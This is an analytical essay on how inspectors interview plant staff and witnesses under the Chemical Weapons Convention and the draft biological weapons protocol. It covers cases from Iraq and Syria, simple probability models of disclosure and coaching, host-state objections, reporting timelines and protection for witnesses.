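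An earlier case shows both the value and the danger of interviewing people abroad. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, defected in 1995 to Jordan, where UN inspectors questioned him. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, he and other senior Iraqis revealed that inspections had deterred Iraq from resuming banned work. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 and died within days in an attack on the house where he was staying.

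Even with the Security Council's backing and an army assembling on the border, inspectors got 14 private interviews, about a quarter of those they asked for. This record is more useful as evidence about consent than about how many violations private interviews would reveal. The search after the invasion found no stockpiles, so the scientists may have had none to disclose.

### Interviews in Syria

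The OPCW has investigated chemical attacks in Syria mainly through an ad hoc fact-finding mission that it created in 2014. Many witnesses lived in rebel-held areas or had fled, so the mission often interviewed people in neighbouring countries, where Syrian officials could not insist on attending.

Arguments about who had influenced the witnesses continued even after interviews were moved abroad. After an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the mission interviewed more than 30 people, some in Damascus and others in a second country. Later that month, Russia and Syria brought a group of Douma residents to The Hague to tell diplomats that there had been no chemical attack. The Secretariat had recommended that its own mission interview them first. Britain, France and the United States refused to attend.

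The mission found reasonable grounds in 2019 to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Russia rejected this finding, and two former inspectors disputed it, mainly on technical grounds. Supporters of the finding could say that the government accused of the attack was watching the witnesses who spoke in Damascus, while Russia could say that opposition groups had helped to choose the witnesses abroad. Interviewing people without a host representative removes one source of pressure, but inspectors still need to record how they found each person and who spoke to that person beforehand.

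Since Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW has gained access to experts from the old weapons programme as well as people who suffered from the weapons. An official of the new government would have much less reason to silence these experts. But someone who had filled bombs for Assad could still fear that official, because the new authorities might prosecute. So even a friendly government's representative may discourage an interviewee, depending on what the government would do with a confession.

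### How much privacy could be worth

A simple calculation shows why inspectors care so much about interviewing employees in private. Suppose a site is breaking the rules and ten employees know it. Assume, for illustration, that each would disclose the violation with probability 0.02 if an official were listening and 0.20 in private. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one discloses it is 1 − (1 − p)^10, where p is each person's probability. This is about 18 per cent with an official present and 89 per cent in private.

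Privacy also makes silence more informative. Suppose the inspectors initially think a violation at the site is as likely as not, and employees never report a violation that didn't happen. If all ten employees report nothing with an official present, the probability of a violation falls only from 50 to 45 per cent, because employees at a site with a violation would usually have kept quiet too. If all ten report nothing in private, it falls to about 10 per cent. A government that is complying therefore has a reason to want private interviews, since its employees' denials would be much stronger evidence.

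The Iraqi experience suggests a lower estimate. If each person has a one-in-four chance of accepting a private interview and otherwise speaks in front of an official, the average probability of disclosure falls to 0.065 per person, and the chance of at least one disclosure is about 49 per cent. That chance could easily be lower, since the people with the most to reveal may be the most afraid to accept.

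Coaching is a bigger problem for the calculation, because it makes the employees' decisions depend on one another. Suppose there is an even chance that, before the inspectors arrive, management gathers all ten employees, gives them a story and frightens them into keeping to it. If this happens, nobody talks; otherwise, each employee discloses the violation with probability 0.40. Any one employee still has a 0.20 chance of talking, but the chance of at least one disclosure falls from 89 to about 50 per cent. Interviewing twenty people instead of ten would hardly raise that chance, because the main uncertainty is whether the meeting took place.

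| Assumption about the ten interviews | Chance of at least one disclosure at a guilty site | Probability of guilt if nobody discloses anything |
|---|---|---|
| An official attends all of them | 18% | 45% |
| All are private and the employees decide independently | 89% | 10% |
| Each employee has a one-in-four chance of accepting privacy | 49% | 34% |
| All are private, with an even chance that managers have silenced everyone | 50% | 33% |

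Private interviews make coaching easier to detect, though they do not prevent it, since it happens before anyone enters the room. Ten people who have memorised the same explanation for a purification unit may agree on its purpose but disagree about who installed it, particularly if inspectors question them separately and no official can tell the next person what came up. If the same official attends every interview, management can correct its story as the day goes on.

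### Why states want a representative present

Governments have some good reasons to distrust private interviews. An inspector could bully a witness, offer a visa in return for an accusation or ask about something unrelated to the treaty. Iraq complained that the UN inspectors of the 1990s were gathering intelligence that others might use for hostile purposes. In its own account of that period, UNMOVIC accepted that close cooperation with some governments had created a strong perception that the inspectors were not independent. A host representative who hears the questions can at least tell whether they concern relevant subjects, such as fermenters, or unrelated ones, such as air defences.

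Secrets are harder to protect if no host state official attends the interview. Both treaty texts let the host state object to questions, and the BWC draft allows objections on grounds of national security and commercial confidentiality, but an official who learns of a question afterwards is too late to prevent the answer. This is a serious objection to private interviews for a pharmaceutical company, whose employee might give away years of work in one sentence. Inspectors could partly address it by showing the host state a list of topics in advance, but this would also help management prepare its staff.

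Accuracy is a weaker argument for having an official present. A representative may correct a misheard number, and misunderstandings are common. UNMOVIC found that a second translator often interpreted a document differently from the first. It also warned inspectors against treating interviews like courtroom testimony and picking apart imprecise answers. But its remedy was to have enough good interpreters and let people speak their own language, even when they knew English well. That deals with the problem without an official, and an inspector can also read the answers back to the employee.

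Private interviews may produce some false accusations too. If each of ten employees at an innocent site had a 1 per cent chance of inventing a violation, inspectors would hear at least one false accusation at nearly one in ten such sites. A representative in the room might discourage false accusations but would also discourage true ones. A better safeguard is to check what people say against records, equipment and other witnesses before anyone acts on it.

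The strongest reason for the presence rule is that states accept it. UNMOVIC noted that its powers came from a postwar enforcement measure and were unlikely to be a model for later inspections. Governments join the CWC by choice, and many would hesitate to let foreigners question their weapons scientists in private. Allowing only supervised interviews at 5,000 plants may achieve more than allowing private interviews under a treaty with few members.

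The presence rule is probably reasonable for routine inspections, since most site operators have nothing to hide and inspectors mainly need engineers to explain what they see. The rule is much more harmful when a state is under suspicion, because an official's presence is then most likely to suppress the information that the inspectors came for. The BWC draft's field rule is a more promising starting point for these cases, but it would need to make privacy the default, withhold interview records from the host state and let inspectors bring their own interpreters. A representative could still watch through a window, which would guard against bullying but do little to protect trade secrets.

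## Objections, refusals and the inspection report

A host representative who attends an interview can also interrupt it. Paragraph 46 of Part II, the CWC's interview clause, sets out a procedure for disputed questions:

1. Inspectors may request only information that they need for the inspection, and the host state must supply it.
2. The host state may object to a question as not relevant to the inspection.
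3. The head of the team may insist, stating why the question is relevant.
4. The question then goes to the host state in writing, for reply.
5. The team may note in its report any refusal to permit an interview or allow an answer, along with any explanation.

Nobody rules on the objection. The host state cannot strike out the question, and the team leader cannot make the employee answer it, so in practice someone other than the employee answers. The clause neither requires the host state to give reasons nor limits the number of objections. A determined official could object to every question and turn the interview into a written exchange, though the team could report this as poor cooperation.

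Whether a question is relevant depends on the inspection mandate. According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a UK government guide for chemical plants, the mandate for a routine inspection generally directs inspectors to check that the site's declared data are consistent, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals (the ones with the closest links to weapons), and that nobody is diverting listed chemicals to prohibited uses. A question about how many tonnes left the warehouse last year is plainly relevant to these checks, while one about next year's prices is not. A question about who the customers are is harder to judge, because it bears on diversion but a customer list is also one of the things a company most wants to keep from outsiders.

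Host states probably settle many such disputes before anyone formally objects. British escort teams usually consist of two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. The UK government tells companies that the escorts will help answer the inspectors' questions, protect confidential company information and keep the inspectors within the limits of the CWC. Inspection reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often host states object or how often inspection team leaders insist.

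### What a written answer leaves out

The written reply comes from the host state, not from the employee the inspectors asked. An official can first consult the plant's lawyers, read the file and find out what other employees have said. The inspectors lose the employee's first reaction and any detail the employee would have mentioned without seeing its importance. They also cannot compare several people's accounts, because the government sends one account on behalf of everyone.

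The biggest disadvantage of written replies is that inspectors cannot follow up immediately. If an operator says in an interview that a machine ran at night, an inspector can ask right away who was on shift. After a written reply that the machine "operated as required", the inspector has to submit another written question, and time on site is short. Paragraph 46 sets no deadline for the reply, so it could arrive after the team has left.

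A written answer is poor evidence of what the operator knows, but it has the advantage of being fairly good evidence of the government's official position. An operator who gets a date wrong may just have a poor memory, but a government that signs a false statement has committed itself to it. Inspectors can check the answer against the records, and other governments can check it against whatever comes to light later.

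Inspectors who expect a slow reply can instead use paragraph 51 of Part II, under which the host representative must clear up ambiguities during the inspection. If an ambiguity remains, the inspectors must notify the Secretariat immediately and include the unresolved question in their report, whereas paragraph 46 provides only that they "may" note a refusal. A team leader would therefore do well to present a blocked question as an ambiguity too, if it concerns something the inspectors found unclear. Under the weaker rule in the biological draft, the representative need only make "every reasonable effort" to clear up the ambiguity, with no deadline.

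### Secrecy as a reason to refuse

Paragraph 46 lets the host state object to a question only on grounds of relevance. In a facility investigation, paragraph 34 of the BWC Ad Hoc Group's August 2000 draft would also have let the host state object to questions that "impinge on sensitive national security or commercial proprietary data". If the team leader still thought that the question was relevant and should be answered, he or she could submit it in writing and explain its relevance.

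Explaining why a question is relevant does not answer the new objections. A question about a fermenter's yield may be relevant and still touch on a trade secret, and the draft gives no test for weighing the secret against the need to know. To justify asking about waste from a particular room, investigators may also have to reveal that they suspect the room, and the host state then learns where to clean up. Under the CWC, a team leader has to state relevance, which a short sentence could do, while the draft's wording makes it easier for the host state to demand a fuller account.

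In a field investigation, paragraph 27 lets the interviewee object as well, on any of the same grounds. Witnesses could already decline the whole interview, so this right mainly lets them skip a question without ending the conversation. But the team leader may then send the skipped question to the government. Suppose a nurse has asked the official to leave the room and then declines to say who ordered a change to the death certificates. If the ministry receives that question the next morning, officials can guess what she had been talking about. The team leader "may" submit the question, so he or she could decide not to, but nothing in the paragraph requires the team leader to consider the nurse's safety.

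The same paragraph is more favourable to the nurse on the report. It expressly allows the team to note refusals by the host state, but not refusals by the witness.

### How managed access changes the grounds

Secrecy still matters under the CWC, although paragraph 46 does not mention it. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex, in the text published by the OPCW, lets states take the measures they consider necessary to protect confidentiality, provided they still meet their obligation to demonstrate compliance. States may point out equipment, documents and areas that are sensitive and unrelated to the inspection.

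The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) sorts information by its relation to the treaty. Some is pertinent information that the organisation needs to do its job. Some is unrelated, but the host state discloses it by accident or to show that it is complying. The host state may withhold other unrelated information if doing so is consistent with its obligations. Secret information therefore generally goes to the inspectors under a confidential marking if it is relevant, and can stay secret if it is not. A state may not use a confidential marking to conceal a violation. Under the policy, what counts as related depends on the circumstances of each case, so inspectors and the host state can still dispute relevance during an interview.

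Challenge inspections give the host state more room to withhold information. Under Part X, it negotiates with the team over "the provision of particular information", and it may take measures necessary to protect national security. The rule on confidential data covers only matters unrelated to chemical weapons, but this right has no such limit. A defence ministry could therefore try to withhold an answer that it admits is relevant. However, the state may not use the right to conceal a breach, and if it provides less than full information, it must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion in some other way.

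Part X lists examples of protective measures, such as shrouding equipment, logging off computers and taking papers out of offices. None concerns interviews, but the list is open-ended and some of the measures adapt well to them. The host state may restrict the analysis of a sample to whether listed chemicals are present or absent. The equivalent for an interview would be a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reactor has ever held a particular precursor. In exceptional cases the host state may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site, and it could likewise offer to let an employee answer one inspector instead of the whole team.

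These substitutes protect secrets, but a yes-or-no answer is easy to rehearse and gives inspectors little to check. It would still be better than a refusal, particularly if several employees had to answer the same question separately.

The biological draft has a similar list, with similar duties to offer alternatives and not to hide violations. One item, which fits interviews quite well, lets the host state identify the products and processes that involve secrets and ask for the strictest protection for anything it releases about them. But the host state would also have the final say on access, so it could object to a question on grounds of secrecy and then decide how much to provide instead. The CWC's duty to furnish necessary information favors disclosure.

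### From the refusal to the Executive Council

The consequences of a refusal under the CWC depend on the written record. After a routine inspection, the team meets the host representatives and the people responsible for the site, and gives them its preliminary findings in writing. The host representative countersigns the findings to acknowledge having seen them, which does not signify agreement. The meeting must finish within 24 hours of the end of the inspection, and is the host state's last chance to answer a question it blocked earlier.

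Within ten days of the inspection, the inspectors complete a factual report. Paragraph 46 makes noting a refusal optional, but the report must describe how the host state cooperated, so a refusal that hampered the inspection would be hard to leave out. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may attach their own observations, so they could record different views on whether an objection was reasonable or a delaying tactic.

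The report goes to the host state at once. Any written comments from the host state are annexed, and the report and comments must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. The host state can therefore dispute the inspectors' account of a refusal, but the rules for routine inspections give it no right to delete that account.

Under paragraph 64, the Director-General must ask the host state for clarification if the report contains uncertainties or if cooperation fell below the required standard. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis* confirms that inadequate cooperation by facility staff is enough to require this. The paragraph sets no deadline for the host state's answer.

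The grounds for referral to the Executive Council are narrower. Under paragraph 65, the Director-General must inform the Council "without delay" if the uncertainties cannot be removed or if the facts suggest a breach, but poor cooperation is not itself a ground. A report that describes an obstructive official but identifies no unanswered question might therefore lead only to an exchange of letters. Inspectors can reduce that risk by recording the uncertainty that a refusal leaves. For example, after writing that "the host state did not let the operator answer", they can add that "the team could not establish what the unit produced in March".

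Other governments may not hear about the refusal in the meantime. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site notes that the Secretariat need not give reports of routine inspections to all members. A suspicious government that does not know about the refusal has less reason to use its powers under Article IX, which are stronger than the Director-General's letter. It can have the Council demand clarification from the other state, which must supply it within ten days. If the answer is inadequate, the Council may call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts, and the dissatisfied government can ask for a special session.

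Reports on a challenge inspection are due sooner and shared more widely. The preliminary report goes to the accusing state, the host state and the Council within 72 hours of the team's return to its normal place of work. The host state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and may identify confidential information, unrelated to chemical weapons, that it wants to keep inside the Secretariat. The Secretariat adopts such proposals where possible, but at its own discretion. The final report is due within 30 days and goes to every member state. It contains the team's assessment of how far the host state cooperated and whether this allowed the team to fulfil its mandate.

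The Council must then address whether a breach has occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to request the inspection. It can recommend action to the Conference of the States Parties, including measures under Article XII, which covers sanctions.

### Reports and deletions in the biological draft

The biological draft gives the host state more opportunities to influence the record. At the closing meeting of an investigation, the state could ask the team to delete any information in the preliminary findings that the state considered unrelated. If the team refused, it could keep the information but would have to treat it as confidential.

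The team would then send the host state an interim report, within 14 days of a facility investigation or 30 days of a field investigation. The host state could identify information that was both confidential and unrelated to the suspicion, though delegations had not agreed whether it would have 10 or 30 days to do so. The team "as a rule, should remove" that information. It would also incorporate the host state's other comments wherever possible, whereas the CWC's routine procedure keeps them in an annex, so readers can tell who wrote what.

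These rules would not allow a host state to delete information merely because it was embarrassing. An answer that pointed to weapons work would be related to the suspicion and should be kept. The danger is losing details that look unrelated until somebody combines them, such as the name of a haulage company or the date of a technician's leave. A team under pressure to finish its report could easily agree to delete them, and a later team could not recover them.

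The draft also requires a "factual description" of the host state's cooperation and how far this allowed the team to do its work. For challenge inspections, the CWC requires an "assessment" of the same points. Under the draft, investigators could write that an official blocked nine questions, but it is less certain whether they could add that the objections seemed unreasonable.

The draft's executive council would review the final report and address any concerns about non-compliance. Delegations had bracketed the words that would also let it "decide on" those concerns. The council would be required to send the report to all members only if it concluded that further action on non-compliance might be necessary. Most member governments might therefore not learn of a refusal that the council considered harmless.

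### Whether silence counts against the host state

Courts sometimes draw an adverse inference from silence, treating a party's failure to answer as evidence that the answer would have hurt it. Neither treaty text authorises inspectors to do this or expressly prohibits it, but the CWC does require a factual report. Inspectors can report as fact that a government refused to let an engineer speak, but they would be drawing a conclusion if they added that it did so to hide a nerve-agent production line. The safest reading is that inspectors should record the refusal and leave the conclusion to others.

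The Executive Council has more freedom. It must address whether a breach occurred, and the CWC contains no rules of evidence that would stop its members from giving weight to a refusal. They may not need to infer anything from the refusal, because a state that fails to furnish necessary information has already broken paragraph 46, and the Council can act on that failure without deciding what the state was hiding.

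The significance of silence depends on who stayed silent. An employee may fear prosecution or a manager, or may just dislike being questioned by foreigners. Treating a technician's silence as proof of the government's guilt would also penalise employees for relying on the American reading of the CWC or on the consent rule in the draft BWC protocol. There are fewer innocent explanations when a government withholds the information and offers no substitute.

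The strength of the inference also depends on how many innocent states would refuse. Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that a site is in violation. If 60 per cent of guilty hosts and 30 per cent of innocent ones would block a certain question on grounds of secrecy, a refusal raises the probability only to 33 per cent. Suppose the inspectors then offer to accept a yes-or-no answer that would protect the secret. If 50 per cent of guilty hosts and 5 per cent of innocent ones would refuse both requests, two refusals raise the probability to 71 per cent. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Inspectors learn less from a refusal when a treaty provides more good excuses for not answering.

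One argument against the additional grounds for refusal in the biological draft is that an honest pharmaceutical company would often invoke them in good faith, which would make a weapons laboratory's refusals look ordinary.

### What happens to the interviewee's words

The CWC's elaborate confidentiality rules mostly protect states. Under OPCW policy, "information" covers knowledge in almost any form, even if it is false, so a spoken answer should count even if nobody wrote it down. Information becomes confidential if the state that supplied it and to which it refers says so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the treaty. OPCW (2008) guidance on declarations gives a state ultimate authority over the classification of what it provides, and the employee who spoke has no say. A state may also consent to the release of information that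 refers to it, and the Confidentiality Annex does not require it to ask the employee first.

The policy does consider the employee's interests in one place. When deciding whether something is confidential, the Director-General must weigh the damage that disclosure could do to several parties, including "any national of a State Party". That could cover a chemist who might lose a job or suffer more serious harm.

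The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids inspectors from passing on what they learn to any unauthorised person, even after they leave the organisation. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after their employment ends. They also may not record unrelated information they learn by chance, so if the host state fails to prevent an answer, the answer's relevance can be disputed again when somebody writes it down.

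The inspectors' papers also have the same protection as a diplomat's, so the host state may not search or seize them. The team may use codes to communicate with headquarters. British plants are asked to provide access to a shredder and a lockable room, which the inspectors seal whenever they leave it.

An interviewee's own government can still learn what was said by asking for copies under paragraph 50 of Part II. India's treaty authority, the NACWC, reminds escort teams of this right in its guidance. Inspectors' papers are protected, so an official may not open an inspector's briefcase, but the duty to hand over copies still applies.

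Inspectors could argue for a narrower reading of paragraph 50, which refers to information about facilities and so might not cover a note that a witness seemed frightened. The argument is reasonable, but an employee would be unwise to rely on it, because a note of what the employee said about a reactor is clearly about the facility. Copies also let officials who were not in the room read what the employee said.

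In a challenge inspection, the accusing state may send an observer if the host state agrees. The inspection team must keep the observer informed of its findings, and the observer may contact the accusing state's embassy throughout the inspection. An employee's remark could therefore reach a hostile government the same day, making it easier for the employee's own government to call it treason.

Witnesses are most exposed after an alleged chemical attack. Under Part XI, the final report must refer to supporting evidence "such as the records of interviews", and the Director-General sends it to all member states, one of which may have carried out the attack. The Confidentiality Annex allows the Secretariat to make a report less sensitive before sending it out, and removing witnesses' names would be an obvious use of this power. But the annex expressly calls for information to be stored in a form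 that hides the identity of the facility, as far as effective verification allows, and contains no such instruction about people.

After a routine inspection, by contrast, other governments may never learn that a candid employee exists, so they may not protest if the host state punishes that employee. Part II does not ban retaliation, so inspectors would have no specific rule to invoke if an employee gave them a damaging answer and later lost their job.

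### One question under both procedures

In the castor-oil example from the earlier sections, another government suspects the factory of purifying ricin. Inspectors ask the operator of the extraction line what comes out of the unexplained purification unit and who collects it. The host representative interrupts to say that the unit makes an ingredient for a cosmetics company under a secrecy contract.

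In a CWC challenge inspection, the government's representative has to argue that the question is irrelevant, because paragraph 46 allows no other objection. The team leader replies that the accusation concerns this unit, and the question goes to the government in writing. The government answers that the unit strips protein from a cosmetic ingredient and that the customer's name has nothing to do with weapons. Because it has withheld information, the government must offer an alternative. It lets the inspectors test the residue only for ricin and shows them delivery notes with the customer's name covered.

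The test finds traces of ricin, which is unsurprising in a factory full of castor beans. The inspectors now need to know where the protein goes. In a conversation, they would have asked the operator that next, and the operator might have mentioned the van that comes on Thursdays. Instead, the government answers a second question in writing, saying that the protein goes to waste. The inspectors can ask for the waste records, but they can't ask about the van because they don't know it exists.

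In a biological facility investigation, the operator must first agree to the interview. The representative can then object to a question on commercial grounds without disputing that it is relevant. To press the question, the team leader has to explain the reason for it, for example that the team suspects the unit of separating ricin and wants to trace the protein. If the government declines to answer, it must still make a reasonable effort to show that it is complying, but the investigators need its permission to take a sample.

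Suppose that it gives permission, one sample goes to an outside laboratory, both inspections end on 1 June, and the CWC team is back in The Hague on 3 June. The table shows the latest dates for each stage. Where the biological draft has two dates, delegations had not agreed on the time for comments.

| Stage | CWC challenge inspection | BWC facility investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Host state receives preliminary findings | 2 June | 2 June |
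| Accusing state receives a written report | Soon after 6 June | No date set |
| Host state receives a fuller report to comment on | 21 June | 15 June |
| Director-General receives the final report | 1 July | 29 December or 24 January |
| All member states receive the final report | Promptly afterwards | Only if the council sees a possible need for further action on non-compliance |

The biological timetable is long mainly because the laboratory may take six months. Some of that wait is reasonable, since identifying a microbe or toxin can be slow, but the draft also delays the record of a refused interview until the laboratory results arrive. By January the operator may have left the factory, and the biological rules for facility investigations would then give a second team no way to question him.

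Under the CWC, the Council would learn of the refusal within about a week, while the delivery notes still existed and the operator still worked on the line. It could press the government for the customer's name or ask why the operator had not been allowed to speak, but it could not order a private interview, and the operator's account would still be missing from the file.

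## Fitting interviews into an inspection

A CWC challenge inspection and a BWC facility investigation each last at most 84 hours, nights included. Inspectors have to fit interviews into that time along with touring the site, reading records and overseeing sampling. Interpretation, shift patterns and slow written replies use up some of the 84 hours, so the timetable can limit questioning as much as the interview clause does.

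### Notice and time limits

The CWC's three schedules list chemicals roughly in order of risk, with the most dangerous in Schedule 1. A further category covers plants that make other organic chemicals. Plants with less dangerous chemicals get more warning, and inspectors have less time there. The CWC limits in the table come from the National Authority CWC's *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for Indian escort officers, and the BWC limits from the BWC Ad Hoc Group's August 2000 draft.

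| Inspection | Minimum notice | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| CWC, Schedule 1 facility | 24 hours | Depends on the risk the facility poses |
| CWC, Schedule 2 plant | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| CWC, Schedule 3 plant | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| CWC, other chemical plant | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| CWC challenge inspection | 12 hours before the team enters the country | 84 hours |
| BWC facility investigation | 12 hours before the team enters the country | 84 consecutive hours |
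| BWC field investigation | 12 hours before the team enters the country | 30 days |

Inspectors cannot extend any of these periods unless the host state agrees, and extending a field investigation also requires permission from the BWC draft's executive council. A host state that puts off an interview until the last afternoon can therefore refuse to make up the lost time, although the inspectors can report the delay.

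The time limits for each type of inspection run from different points. A routine CWC inspection begins when the opening briefing ends. The 84 hours of a BWC facility investigation begin when the team gains access to the site, so they exclude the briefing, which lasts up to three hours, and the planning that follows it. The 30 days of a field investigation run from the end of the entry formalities until the team leaves the country, so they include the journey to the area, for which delegations had provisionally allowed up to 48 hours.

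Advance notice of an inspection gives plant staff time to prepare. India's National Authority CWC sends escorts to a plant a day or two before the inspectors arrive, to get to know the site and its confidentiality rules. Managers can use the time to tell employees what to expect, though dishonest managers can also use it to tell them what to say.

In a challenge inspection, the host state has more time before the first interview than the 12 hours' notice suggests. Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has up to 36 hours after the team arrives in the country to bring the inspectors to the site's perimeter. Negotiations over where the perimeter runs can continue until 72 hours after arrival. A host state that used all of this time would have at least three and a half days between the notice and the first interview, which is as long as the inspection itself. The BWC draft allows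 24 hours for the journey to the perimeter, but delegations had left blank the time allowed for settling the perimeter after that.

Employees may also leave before anyone can question them. Under the BWC draft, investigators can watch a suspected site's exits and inspect some of the vehicles that come out, but they cannot inspect people or personal cars. A technician could therefore drive home if they or their manager did not want them to meet the team.

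### Arranging an interview

A CWC team drafts an inspection plan in The Hague after studying the site's declarations and earlier inspection reports. At the site, the team adjusts the plan after the briefing and any tour, and gives the host state a copy. The general rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site do not require the plan to name interviewees and contain no procedure for booking an interview.

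The BWC draft is more specific. Before a facility investigation starts, the host state receives the team's plan, including the list of staff to be interviewed. The team must also give advance notice of interview requests, though the draft does not specify how much. The rule for field investigations is looser. The team announces the timing of interviews with particular people "where relevant", and the host state may suggest other times.

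Listing interviewees in advance helps a facility release them from their work, but it also gives management a list of people to coach. Investigators could reduce this problem by naming only the obvious people at first and adding others later, so that those added have less time to rehearse.

CWC inspectors must avoid "unnecessarily hampering or delaying" a plant's operation, and BWC investigators must avoid "unduly hindering" it. If only one person on the shift can run a reactor, inspectors might have to wait for the shift to change or interview that person in the control room. A host representative could also use the rule as an excuse for delay, but the team could point out that the same CWC paragraph calls for the "timely and effective" performance of its work.

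Interpreters are another constraint. In a BWC facility investigation, as under the CWC, the host state provides or arranges interpretation and the inspectorate pays. The manual from India's National Authority CWC includes a sample inspection notice with a request for two "technically qualified" interpreters for a team of four. If the team splits into pairs, and one pair needs an interpreter to read records while the other needs one to tour the plant, nobody is left to interpret a separate interview. Technical qualifications matter too, because an interpreter who confuses a precursor with a by-product could make an innocent answer seem suspicious.

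The BWC draft limits a facility investigation team to 20 people, and the Director-General needs the host state's agreement to send more. The team may split into at most two subgroups unless the host state agrees to more. The draft does not make clear whether the members watching the exits count as a subgroup. If they do, only one other subgroup can work inside.

A field investigation team can have 30 people, and the field rules set no limit on subgroups. Over 30 days, that gives 900 person-days, compared with 70 for a facility investigation with 20 people over 84 hours. Field investigators need more time because they have a large area to cover. But the draft therefore allows far less questioning at a suspected weapons laboratory, where the host state has most reason to resist it, than in a town with an unexplained outbreak.

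### Questions in routine inspections

There is little public evidence of how CWC inspectors question people. The inspectors' reports are confidential, and the published guidance mostly covers how to host an inspection, without describing past ones.

An OPCW fact sheet reprinted by India's National Authority CWC describes routine inspections as "cooperative events" in which teams "do not adopt an investigative approach". In the manual's checklist for escorts, one group of inspectors tours the plant while another reviews the records, and then everyone meets to clear up remaining points. The checklist has no separate step for interviews, so most questioning probably takes place during the tour or the records review, without anyone calling it an interview.

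Staff probably have to explain what happens in the areas that inspectors visit. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors may look at the places where ingredients arrive, the pipes to and from the reactors, the control equipment, and the areas for waste and substandard product. A storekeeper might have to explain how a delivery reaches the reactor, and an operator might have to describe what happens to a batch that fails its quality test.

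Inspections of plants that make unscheduled chemicals are shallower, and the manual compares them to a site tour. The rule reproduced on Acts Online limits them to 24 hours. If the working day lasts ten hours, one group doing only interviews could hold six of 90 minutes each, and a group that also had to see the plant might manage two or three.

The manual also tells escorts to resolve ambiguities in consultation with facility personnel, so an escort may end up answering for the staff.

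There are no public figures on how often staff refuse to answer or how often inspectors report a refusal. According to the manual, the Director-General closes an inspection with a letter if no clarification is needed. Neither these letters nor the requests for clarification are public, so the lack of known disputes could mean that staff answer freely, that inspectors rarely press them, or that both sides settle disagreements in private.

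### The American rules

The most detailed public rules on interviews are in a template that the US government wrote for agreements with the OPCW on inspecting Schedule 1 sites. The template is a supplement to Part 716 of the US commerce regulations. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Schedule 1 Model Facility Agreement*, an interview proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors submit the names or positions of the people they want to see.
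2. The government may ask for the questions in writing beforehand, and may recommend interviewing people one at a time or as a panel.
3. The government makes each person available within 24 hours of the formal request, unless the two sides agree otherwise.
4. A government representative and a member of the facility's staff take part, and the government may also require a lawyer to attend.
5. The interviewee, the representatives and the lawyer may interrupt the interview to consult one another.

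Asking for someone by position is useful because inspectors may know that they need the night-shift operator without knowing who that is. The deadline also stops a facility from delaying indefinitely. But the other rules let a facility rehearse answers to written questions beforehand and correct answers during pauses in the interview. A panel saves time, but employees hear each other's answers, so inspectors cannot compare independent accounts. The government can only recommend a panel, and a team with enough time would do well to decline.

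Outside interviews, inspectors may communicate with facility staff only through the host state's representatives, so they cannot casually ask an operator what a valve does. To hear the operator's own explanation, they have to request an interview and perhaps wait a day for it.

The template also gives the government a right to restrict interviews to information directly related to the inspection's mandate or purpose. This right seems firmer than the CWC's objection procedure, under which inspectors can still put a disputed question in writing. But under the template, the CWC prevails if the two conflict, so inspectors should still be able to submit written questions.

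An earlier version, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Schedule 1 Model Facility Agreement*, includes blank attachments for each site to complete. One is for interview procedures, and another has spaces for the number of interpreters and the estimated interpretation time. A third has a heading for procedures to give the host state copies of material, including inspectors' notebooks. The US government apparently did not consider an inspector's interview notes private, even from the interviewee's own government.

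These are a host's preferred terms. An agreement based on them takes effect only when the OPCW's Executive Council approves it and both sides sign. Other governments may have agreed to quite different terms. These terms are good evidence of what a wealthy country with a large chemical industry wanted to control, but less so of what inspectors usually encounter.

The American rules for challenge inspections do not cover questioning staff. Under the *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies when it escorts inspectors, a facility has four hours to consent to an inspection. If it does not, the government seeks a criminal warrant. A warrant can get inspectors into the facility, but it is unlikely to make an employee answer questions, because the Constitution protects against self-incrimination.

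BIS tries to keep inspections within ordinary working hours, but they can also take place outside those hours. An inspector could therefore ask to meet night-shift workers during their shift. After the inspection, BIS sends the facility the final report for comment, so an employer may read anything the inspectors wrote about its employees' answers.

### Trial visits to biological sites

In the mid-1990s, several governments held trial visits to biological sites to show the Ad Hoc Group whether such visits would work. The visits involved no accusation, so they were closer to a routine CWC inspection than to a facility investigation. *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) summarises three trials that governments reported to the group in July 1996.

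After holding a practice visit at a biodefence facility, Canada concluded that cross-referencing data was the most effective way to clear up apparent discrepancies and build overall confidence. This supports using interviews alongside records, although the conclusion does not specifically mention what staff said.

Britain and Brazil ran a joint visit to the Instituto Butantan in São Paulo, which makes vaccines and antivenoms. Their team used on-site methods identified by an earlier group of government experts, whose list included interviewing, visual inspection, equipment checks and records audits. The two governments reported that these methods "worked exceptionally well in combination". The visit gave both sides a chance to discuss the site's declaration and correct omissions or misunderstandings. Even in a short time, the team gained a much better understanding of the site without harming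 commercial interests or causing the staff undue inconvenience.

Australia ran a trial inspection of a biotechnology company to learn whether inspectors could verify a declaration, whether inspections might deter violations, and how much they would disrupt a business. To protect trade secrets, the inspectors saw only a random selection of production records. They concluded that an inspection could avoid disrupting production or exposing confidential information, and that a system of such inspections would significantly deter cheating.

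According to Pearson, delegations that doubted the value of visits worried about cost, the burden on industry and the loss of confidential commercial information. The three successful trial visits addressed some of these fears by showing that a team could look around a working laboratory and talk to its staff without stopping its work, though a less careful team might still cause trouble.

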